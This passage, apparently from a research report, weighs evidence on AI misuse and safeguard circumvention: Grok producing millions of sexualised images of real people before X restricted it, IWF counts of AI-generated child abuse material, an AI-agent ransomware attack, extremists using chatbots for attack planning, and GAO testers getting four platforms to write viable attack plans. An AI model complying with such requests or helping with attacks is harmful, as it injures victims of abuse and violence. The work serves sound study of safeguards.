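The closest case to a natural experiment on safeguards occurred in the winter of 2025–26 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok publicly posts the images people request through its account on the social network X, so researchers could count them before and after X restricted the tool.

### What Grok allowed and when X restricted it

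X users prompt Grok by mentioning its account, often in a reply to someone else's post. Requests to undress people in photos grew through December 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. Newswav reported that a feature for altering real photos launched on 29 December. It was free at first, with daily limits. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times that interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

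X restricted image creation through the Grok account in two steps. On 8 January, or 9 January in some reports, it limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and TechSpot (2026) quotes X as saying that these applied to subscribers too. X also blocked such images of real people in countries where they are illegal, according to DW. Neither step restricted Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

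### Three million images, or 1.8 million

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues got these totals from a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million over the nine days, were sexualised pictures of women.

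The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million images from those 11 days, that share gives an estimate of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error is small:

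95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The margin of error is about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for sexualised images of children is less precise because the sample contained only 101 of them. That estimate is about 23,000, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Definitions affect these estimates much more than sampling error does. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, close to the Times estimate. Neither count required evidence that the person was real or had not consented, so both probably include some images that nobody objected to.

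### Output after the restrictions

AI Forensics measured the share of Grok images that showed someone wearing very little, such as underwear or a bikini, before and after X introduced the paywall. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, and found that the share was 53%. By 13 and 14 January, after the paywall, it was below 10%. Relative to Grok's other images, these images fell by about 90%, from about 113 for every 100 others to at most 11.

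The paywall also cut the total number of images. Verified users, who are roughly the paying ones, had made 22% of the images before it and made virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the number of images showing people in minimal clothing would have fallen to about 4% of its earlier level:

0.22 × (10 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.04

This is only a rough guide, since some people may have subscribed to keep using the tool, and others may have lost interest.

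The largest study of the period after both restrictions is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026). They collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as fulfilled requests for sexualised images of real people, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the figure to 2.94%.

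| Period | Access to the public Grok account | Images posted | Sexualised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 30 December | Free, with the editing feature from 29 December | 311,762 | No separate estimate |
| 31 December to 8 January | Free until the paywall | More than 4.4 million | At least 41%, women only (Conger and colleagues); 65%, including men and children, from 29 December (CCDH) |
| 13 to 14 January | Subscribers only | Unknown | Below 10% in minimal clothing (AI Forensics) |
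| 19 February to 27 March | Subscribers only, with technical limits | Unknown | About 3%, confirmed requests involving real people (Fontana and colleagues) |

The table doesn't show that abuse fell from 65% to 3%, because CCDH judged only the picture, whereas Fontana and colleagues also required a sexualising request about a real person. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether prevalence rose or fell. Only the AI Forensics figures cover similar images from before and after a restriction.

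Further evidence suggests that Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer images of any kind. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of mentions of Grok in late December were requests for images. In the later study, Grok made an image in only 2.5% of conversations. The first figure counts requests and the second counts images, so the drop was probably large but may be smaller than tenfold.

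Confirmed cases of abuse still appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up more than 6% of image conversations. The cases came from 839 users. The 170 who made repeated requests accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%.

### Tests by reporters and regulators

Some news outlets reported within a day that X's new limits were easy to get around or were not yet working. Reuters then tested the Grok chatbot, rather than the public account. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, chance could explain the drop from 82% to 67%.

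The reporters asked openly, without a jailbreak, and Grok often complied even after they had described the subject as vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers. These results suggest that X had restricted the most visible route but left a similar one open.

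Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. In October it began deciding whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could reach pornography on X without verifying their age, and X changed its systems in response. That finding doesn't measure how often people could get around the limits on Grok.

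### Publicity, novelty and other tools

The rise in December is weak evidence about safeguards because nobody is known to have loosened one on 31 December. X had added an editing feature two days earlier, and then its owner, Elon Musk, advertised what Grok could do. CCDH's total of 4.6 million covers 29 and 30 December as well as the nine days in the Times figure, so Grok may have made about 100,000 images a day on those two days, compared with about 16,000 a day in the previous week. If the totals are comparable, use had already jumped before Musk's post, although a small error in either total would change this estimate a lot.

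The January fall has several possible causes too. X's head of product said that a surge of traffic in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, so some decline was likely anyway. Users may also have lost interest, or been deterred by the investigations or by Musk's warning on 3 January that those who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

The sexualised share of Grok's images fell to below 10% within a week, more likely mainly because of what X did than because users lost interest. A general loss of interest in Grok would have reduced harmless images too, leaving the share roughly the same. Novelty could still explain part of the drop if undressing people was a fad and other uses were not, but CCDH's 65% figure covers the days right up to the paywall and gives no sign that the fad had already faded.

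It is harder to say which step caused the drop. AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, before or just as X announced the technical measures. Perhaps xAI had switched on filters before the announcement, as AI Forensics seems to assume. Paying users, who are easier to identify, may also have asked for fewer such images than anonymous users did. Daily counts split by type of request and type of account could distinguish between these explanations.

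The largest gap in the evidence is whether people who lost access on X made the images elsewhere. They could open the Grok app or website, which AI Forensics found were producing far more explicit material than the public account. In the 2,000 Grok conversations the group examined, the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. These conversations don't show how many of the users came from X, or whether use of the app and website grew after 8 January. Marsh found in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went well beyond Grok, with posts inviting people to undress someone they know. A fall in images on the public account therefore doesn't measure how much the total number of images made fell.

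Even if every user had switched to private tools, the harm would have changed. Grok's public replies put the image under the victim's post, where friends and followers could see it. An image that stays on someone's computer may still be abusive, but it doesn't humiliate the victim in the same way.

### A missing safeguard, not a broken one

AI Forensics wrote that users did not need to circumvent safeguards because Grok responded to simple, direct requests. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, but a written rule offers little protection if it isn't enforced in the model's outputs. The episode mainly shows what happens when a popular tool has weak safeguards and then gets stronger ones.

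The Grok figures are still relevant to circumvention. A jailbreak that always works, is free and is known to everyone would put users in about the same position as in early January, when Grok users on X generated millions of sexualised images. Real jailbreaks usually take some effort to find and eventually stop working, so their effect on misuse should be smaller. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of a typical jailbreak's effect.

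Circumvention in the strict sense began after X added the limits. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute terms people used to evade the safeguards. Their own 1,526 cases are harder to classify. The researchers counted only requests that clearly asked for a sexualised image, and many may have succeeded because the filter was too narrow. X had named bikinis in its announcement, but only 5% of the cases involved swapping clothes for swimwear. Most involved making clothing more revealing in other ways, and many combined several edits. A filter that reacts to particular words or judges each edit separately would miss many of these requests, even if the user was not trying to evade it.

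### Counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has a longer data series. Its analysts assess reports from the public and search for material themselves. They check each image or video against UK law and count realistic AI-generated items separately from drawings and cartoons.

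The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Its total for 2024 and 2025 was 15,036, which implies 7,007 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures for still images in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Period | Reports containing AI-generated material | Still images | Videos |
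|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | 6,994 (calculated) | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The two sources differ slightly, since subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves 4,586 still images rather than 4,512.

The combined total rose by only about 15% in 2025 because still images fell by about a third while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 are 40% more than in all of 2025, but fewer than in all of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's image total will be about 80% higher than in 2024. That would be a large increase, but much smaller than the increase over 2025, when the figure was unusually low.

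The IWF says its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what people report. A single report may lead to many images, so finding one large collection can change a year's total. Analysts found about 36 AI-generated items per report in 2024 and about 16 in 2025. Reports more than doubled in 2025 while the number of items barely rose, and it is unclear which of the two better reflects the amount of abuse.

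Recognising AI material is also getting harder. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often identify an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim. They may therefore count some AI-generated images as photographs, and this error should grow as the tools improve. AI-generated material was still a small part of what the IWF found in 2025, making up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

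Reports from victims provide a partial check because they don't depend on where analysts search. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of apparently faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these fakes involved AI, and reports may have risen partly because more children learned about the service. Even so, both series suggest an increase in 2026.

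### What open models contributed

Videos suddenly appeared as several open video models were released in 2025. IWF analysts saw offenders start using these models immediately, and thought that some had switched from making still images to videos. This would explain why the count of videos rose while the count of images fell, whereas more searching by analysts should have raised both. But the IWF doesn't systematically record this switch, and a change in which sites analysts searched could produce a similar pattern.

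Offenders also fine-tune open models on photographs of abuse, which requires little skill or money. The IWF's published counts don't separate the material by the tool that made it, so they don't show what share came from altered open models, commercial "nudification" apps or hosted services like Grok. They also don't show whether offenders had to remove a model's safeguards or the model never had any. The counts are good evidence that abuse grew as capable tools spread, but they only weakly support the claim that circumvention caused the growth.

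CCDH's estimate that Grok produced 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days is more than three times the number of AI images that the IWF confirmed in six months. Both numbers can be right because they count different things. CCDH included children in revealing clothing and scaled up from a sample, while the IWF counts only items that its analysts have found and judged criminal.

### Why these harms are easier to count

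When a model produces an abusive image, the image itself is the harm, or at least a large part of it, so an analyst who finds one doesn't have to work out whether somebody later used it in an attack. The law defines the worst material, specialist organisations look for it, and some victims recognise themselves. On X, users' requests to Grok were often visible too, so researchers could see what a user had asked for and whether Grok had produced it.

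The request, the output and the harm are usually separate for text and code, and few people see more than one of them. Privately made images are also hard to count, so the data on Grok's public account are much better than the data on its app.

When prohibited help is free, easy and widely advertised, many people who would not have gone looking for it will ask, so a small obstacle can prevent a lot of misuse. This probably applies to cybercrime too, but probably not to the same degree. An idle user can make a bikini picture in seconds, whereas breaking into a company takes persistence even with a model's help. The repeat users who remained on Grok after the restrictions may therefore be a better guide to cybercriminals than those who left. If most serious cyber harm comes from people like that, a paywall or a simple filter would prevent a smaller share of it.

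The method applies to other safeguards better than the numbers do. A company that changes a safeguard could publish weekly counts of the relevant abuse before and after the change. Outsiders can't easily do this alone. X refused Fontana and colleagues access to its data in late 2025, before the restrictions, so they had to collect what they could from public pages.

An EU ban on "nudification" apps started to apply on 2 December 2026. Researchers could compare the use of these apps inside and outside the EU, and check whether people move to open models or hide their location. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of an earlier American law. The study found no drop in activity on three forums where people made such images.

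## Attack statistics and rare severe attacks

A break-in at a company does not show whether AI was involved, unlike the images that Grok posted. Figures from outside the AI companies on AI-enabled attacks therefore depend on how someone judged whether AI was involved, and sometimes nobody made that judgment.

### What the 2026 breach reports count

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the most widely used counts of computer crime. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), the 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who should not have had it.

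Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that this route overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Stolen credentials accounted for 13%, according to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Some coverage treated the 31% as a figure about AI. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) attributed the breaches to "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Verizon said they started with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world", which describes the period, not the attackers. The 31% includes breaches whether or not anyone used AI, so it can't be used as a misuse rate. It also comes from 2025 data, which predates the models released in 2026. Other things changed that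 year too: the share of breaches that came through a supplier or other third party rose by 60%, to 48% of the total.

Verizon studied attackers' use of AI in a different set of cases from the 22,000 breaches. Its AI section examined 793 threat actors in research done with Anthropic, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*. They used AI for an average of 15 attack techniques, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Guru and colleagues, whose study of banned Claude accounts was described earlier, say that some of their results went into Verizon's report. The two sets of findings are therefore not independent, and Verizon's AI section is also limited by which accounts Anthropic catches. If all 793 actors used AI, as the study's design suggests, the findings can't show what share of attackers use it or how many of the 22,000 breaches involved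 it.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* comes closer to a rate because it gives the share of breaches in which attackers used AI. That share was one in four in the 2026 edition, 56% higher than in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), which implies about 16% in 2025. If IBM studied about 600 breaches each year, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five percentage points, so the rise in AI use reported by breached organisations is probably real. Those reports may not match actual use. Victims may miss deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware, the two examples given, and may have become more willing to blame AI as news coverage of it grew.

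Even a perfectly measured share would not show whether the number of attacks grew. The table starts from a hypothetical 1,000 breaches in the first year and gives two ways the share could reach 25% in the second.

| | First year | Second year, if AI only replaced older methods | Second year, if every added AI breach was an extra one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches with AI | 160 | 250 | 280 |
| Breaches without AI | 840 | 750 | 840 |
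| All breaches | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Share with AI | 16% | 25% | 25% |

IBM's percentage is consistent with both the middle column, where criminals changed their tools but caused no additional breaches, and the last column, where AI caused 120 more.

### Complaints and incident databases

Official fraud statistics rest largely on complaints, which record only what victims noticed. Victims may not realize that a voice was cloned, or may blame AI for an ordinary edited photograph. When an agency adds a question about AI to its form, recorded cases rise from zero in the first year, regardless of how much criminals were already using AI. Useful comparisons are possible only from the second year, once people in both years have answered the same question. Even then, cases "involving AI" include those in which the fraudster only used a chatbot to correct spelling.

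Incident databases count something different, usually news events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise events and explain why each counts as an "incident" or a "hazard". One entry, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (OECD, 2026), labels terrorists' use of chatbots an incident because the AI's role was "pivotal" in attacks that caused deaths.

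That entry is dated 13 July 2026, three days after the University of Cambridge published the study of Boko Haram described below, which traces the group's use of AI back to 2023. A chart of entries by date would therefore show several years of a large armed group's activity as a single event in one month. It would also rise if journalists wrote more about AI or if the software that scans the news became better at recognising it. The monitor also has no denominator, since nobody knows how many attacks went unreported or how many reported attacks involved AI that no journalist mentioned. A rising line would therefore be poor evidence that the attack rate was rising, though decent evidence of public concern.

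| Figure | Measured among | What makes a case "AI-enabled" |
|---|---|---|
| 31% of breaches (Verizon) | 22,000 confirmed breaches | Nothing; the figure doesn't depend on AI |
| 15 techniques on average (Verizon, with Anthropic) | 793 threat actors | Use of Anthropic's models, judging by the source of the data |
| One in four breaches (IBM) | Breaches that IBM studied | Attackers' use of AI, such as deepfakes or malware |
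| Incident entries (OECD) | Reported events, with no total to divide by | An automated judgement about AI's role |

None of the four has a category for attackers who got past a safeguard. Breaches in which the model complied after three refusals are therefore counted the same way as those in which it had no safeguards.

### JadePuffer, an attack without a known model

A single well-investigated case can provide details missing from the totals, but it may still include no information about the safeguard. In early July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a late-June attack by someone it calls JadePuffer. Sysdig considered it the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key.

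Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) reports that the attack began with a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The agent then explored the network, collected credentials and searched for sensitive data. After that, it encrypted and destroyed data and delivered the ransom note. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) adds that the agent could change its approach when something went wrong.

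Accounts differ on how independently the agent acted. Mishcon de Reya describes it as working autonomously once deployed, while CyberScoop reports that it did not carry out every step, though it made the attack simpler and faster. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes a colleague at the security firm Expel who pointed out that a person still directed the model and that this person was not skilled. The attacker had stored no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address, so victims could not pay the ransom or expect to get their files back.

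The attacker apparently couldn't organise the extortion itself, but still got through a victim's network and destroyed data. If this reading is right, JadePuffer is evidence of uplift for a novice, and stronger evidence than the large totals provide.

It is not evidence about circumvention, because the traces an agent leaves on a victim's systems are commands and files, which show what it did without identifying the model that chose them. At least four histories would leave much the same traces:

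- The attacker used a hosted model and fooled it with a pretext, so its safeguards failed.
- The attacker used a hosted model whose developer allowed this kind of work, so no safeguard applied.
- The attacker ran an open-weight model that rarely refuses, and had nothing to circumvent.
- A hosted model refused, and the attacker switched to another, so one safeguard held and the attack happened anyway.

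Developers would need to respond differently to each. Only the company that served the model could settle the matter, by matching the times and commands to its logs. If the attacker ran the model privately, any such logs would be under the attacker's control. More cases like this are likely. Assured (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 7 July that attackers would soon manage "fully autonomous attacks". Unless investigators learn to identify models from their behaviour, they will be able to infer very little about whose safeguards are failing from a growing count of such attacks.

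### What former Boko Haram members described

Violent extremists carry out far fewer attacks than ransomware gangs, and attacks in which a chatbot's help mattered are fewer still. Researchers have therefore interviewed the people involved. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The interviews covered both rival factions, including the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

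The interviewees said that, well beyond propaganda, fighters asked AI for help with planning attacks, explosive devices, keeping their communications secret and reviewing missions. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that they also asked how to use newly captured weapons. One former ISWAP member said the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle. The fighters used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

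In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said the factions had "really institutionalised" the technology, with dedicated units and organised training. The Decoder adds that ISIS has reportedly taught people to get past chatbots' safeguards since 2023, and trained Boko Haram commanders to do it. If so, ordinary fighters did not have to find jailbreaks themselves.

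ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that AI helped because "users have successfully circumvented some safeguards". The word "some" leaves open the possibility that other requests failed. The magazine also quotes a former member who describes asking how to build a bomb and getting an answer, which would mean a safeguard was missing rather than circumvented. Much of this use probably involved models from 2023 to 2025, before companies added their strictest filters.

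Unlike any company's logs, the study follows a chatbot's help to a camp where people acted on it. But the 57 interviews were with 27 people, so they aren't 57 independent accounts, and people who have left an armed group may exaggerate its sophistication or play down their own part. Former members also can't reliably say what would have happened without a chatbot. Insurgents learned to fight in small units long before 2023, and this group would eventually have learned the same lesson from losing battles. The study is strong evidence that terrorists have made operational use of AI, but it doesn't give the number of attacks before or after the group started using chatbots.

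Police and court records point to individual cases of attackers using chatbots in richer countries. Investigators found that the man behind the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, and a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates that May, according to ASIS International. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. These cases show that some attackers consult chatbots, but with hundreds of millions of people using them, some attackers would do so even if the answers never helped.

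### The US government's covert tests

In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tried to plan attacks with the four most used AI platforms. The GAO published the result in November as *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to the scenarios, two to each. Each platform produced a plan with a method and a specific target in under 12 hours. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department.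 GAO labels the platforms A to D and doesn't disclose which produced which plan, so readers can't use the audit to rank the companies.

The platforms' safeguards responded in every case, with measures such as refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but the testers got past them using what GAO calls common techniques. These attacks were more ordinary than the UK AI Security Institute's, and they succeeded in subjects where companies have put less effort into filters than they have in biology.

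GAO ran the experiment once per platform, so it has four successes in four attempts. If the chance of success were the same each time, the lowest value that would still produce four out of four at least 5% of the time is

0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A persistent tester might therefore succeed between about half the time and every time. Even the low end is a bad result for the safeguards. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, but the range is too wide to tell whether those changes have helped.

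Account suspensions matter more for a real plotter than for a tester, who can open another account and carry on. By the time the account is closed, the plotter has shown a company what they are planning, and the company may tell the police. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO tested only whether the safeguards could keep a plan from being written, so its results don't show whether the planner would have been arrested.

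GAO also found that the information wasn't new. The platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved directly would require people to plan the same attack with a search engine. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, told reporters that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to our nation". He may well be right, but one round of tests can't show whether the risk is growing.

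A separate request to GAO is closer to the question of misuse. In March 2026, Pfluger (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out attacks. Answering that would take case files and a way to compare plots that used AI with plots that didn't, which covert tests can't provide.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

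Since severe attacks are so rare, another approach is to predict what the first one might look like. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* for Harvard's Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out which decisions led to it. Casper and colleagues argue that specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could enable the attack, and they end with nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. Juelich is a co-author, so this paper and the Boko Haram study are not independent warnings.

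In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper explains that a major event is a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some AI laws. He expects the harm to be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that companies and government institutes already test. He also expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with poor safeguards.

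The first expectation is easy to test, but a bombing or massacre planned with a chatbot would not meet it, because the paper confines its predictions to cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The evidence from Nigeria and from GAO suggests that an attack with conventional weapons is at least as likely to come first. A Boko Haram raid that killed more than 50 people with AI's help would not count for or against the predictions.

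The expectation that an attacker would use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model is hard to prove wrong, because those two groups include almost every model available to an attacker. The only exception is a well-safeguarded closed model, and few people would still call its safeguards good after it had helped kill 50 people. The prediction is falsifiable only if someone decides before the attack which models count as well safeguarded. FAR.AI's published standard for safeguards could be used for this, since a model either met it on a given date or didn't.

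If the prediction holds, decisions about publishing weights would matter for attacks through open-weight models, and known defences could help against attacks through poorly defended hosted models. Further improving the best-defended models would do little to prevent either kind of attack.

### What no attacks, or one, can show

When Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, they treated the first major event as still to come. An absence of attacks is data, though it says less than people tend to assume. If attacks arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in n periods is e^(−rate × n). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the absence leaves reasonably possible:

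e^(−rate × n) = 0.05, so rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the "rule of three", if no attacks occur in n comparable periods, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per period. Months in which chatbots could barely write working code are not comparable to months in which they can run a network intrusion, so they provide little evidence about the attack rate in those later months.

| Which months count as comparable | Months without an attack | Highest plausible rate per year |
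|---|---|---|
| All since ChatGPT's launch, to November 2026 | 48 | 0.75 |
| The past year | 12 | 3 |
| Since Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026 | About 6 | 6 |

A period without catastrophes is less reassuring when the standard of comparison is stricter. The last row means that six months without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of six a year, not that anyone should expect that many. Any confidence in a lower rate has to come from other evidence, such as how few people want to commit mass murder or how hard it is to grow a pathogen.

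The limits also hold only if investigators identify every attack that involved a chatbot. An attack that killed 50 people would be noticed, but investigators might never learn that the attackers had used a chatbot. If they found out only half the time, each limit in the table would double.

A single attack would not settle much either, though it would have very large political effects. One attack in four years would be consistent, at 90% confidence, with a rate anywhere between about one in 80 years and slightly more than one a year.

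Changes in the rate of rare attacks are even harder to detect. If circumvention doubled the rate from one attack in ten years to one in five, the chance of five years without an attack would fall from 61% to 37%, so such a period would hardly distinguish the two rates. The record would probably look the same whether safeguards were preventing half of these attacks or none.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against a related mistake, inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, then combining this with quantitative analysis. This guards against overlooking a danger because it hasn't happened yet. But it doesn't supply the missing data, and a vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely than it is.

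### Faster attacks or additional ones

Much of the evidence fits the view that AI mostly speeds up what attackers already do. GAO's plans used old information. Verizon, quoted by Reuters, warned that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Novices on the crime forums described earlier found little use for AI coding tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects AI to have a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect on terrorism.

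A May 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy goes further, arguing that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that terrorists will turn to exotic weapons, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will use chatbots. A chatbot on a phone is cheap, accessible and adaptable, and Boko Haram's fighters seem to have found it reliable enough.

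The argument that AI leads to additional attacks depends on people who would have failed without it. JadePuffer's operator is the most likely example in the breach data, and a few of the lone operators in Anthropic's reports are similar. Such cases are few, but aggregate figures would not show them because they don't separate novices' attacks from anyone else's.

The two views overlap more than their supporters acknowledge, because saving time can add attacks. Suppose a plot needs 12 weeks of planning and 8 weeks of preparation, and the police have a 5% chance of discovering it each week. About 36% of such plots would be completed. If a chatbot cut the planning to almost nothing, about 66% would be. Completed attacks would nearly double without any new attackers or new information. The effect is smaller if the chatbot's developer reports the plotter, or if preparation already takes most of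 the time.

A ransomware gang that breaks in twice as fast can attack twice as many companies, unless it was limited by negotiating with victims and laundering the money. The number of attacks probably depends more on which of these steps limits the gang than on how capable the AI model is. Neither breach totals nor chatbot tests show which step that is.

A second commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center argues that uplift "becomes observable only when guardrails have failed". That is true for models that refuse reliably, but uplift from models that never refused is already observable. Comparing attacks assisted by those models with attacks assisted by jailbroken ones would help separate the effect of capability from the effect of circumvention. Investigators would first have to record which model an attacker used.

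## A model that turns jailbreak effort into expected misuse

Severe attacks are too rare to count, so a developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate the risk from things it can measure, such as how long experts take to break the safeguards. But seven hours of expert work doesn't translate directly into a number of attacks. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed calculating that number by combining the effort needed to get past the safeguards with an estimate of how long attackers would keep trying.

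The paper calls the result a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its imaginary developer has to show that its AI assistant adds less expected harm per year than a chosen limit, such as a number of deaths. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the paper, says in its post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the purpose was to let developers set thresholds for safeguard tests and base release decisions on them.

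### From hours to expected harm

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts think a real plot would involve. Paid red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled over time. Each answer is scored from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The resulting curve for each red-teamer is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, also criticizes plain success rates because they don't account for the resources an attack takes. It instead measures the chance of a jailbreak within a fixed budget.

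The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. In the test, the developer runs its repairs daily and also after every three fulfilled requests. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next daily repair, whereas a novice would probably have no use for more than about three answers a day.

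The red-team results then go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Its main formula is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

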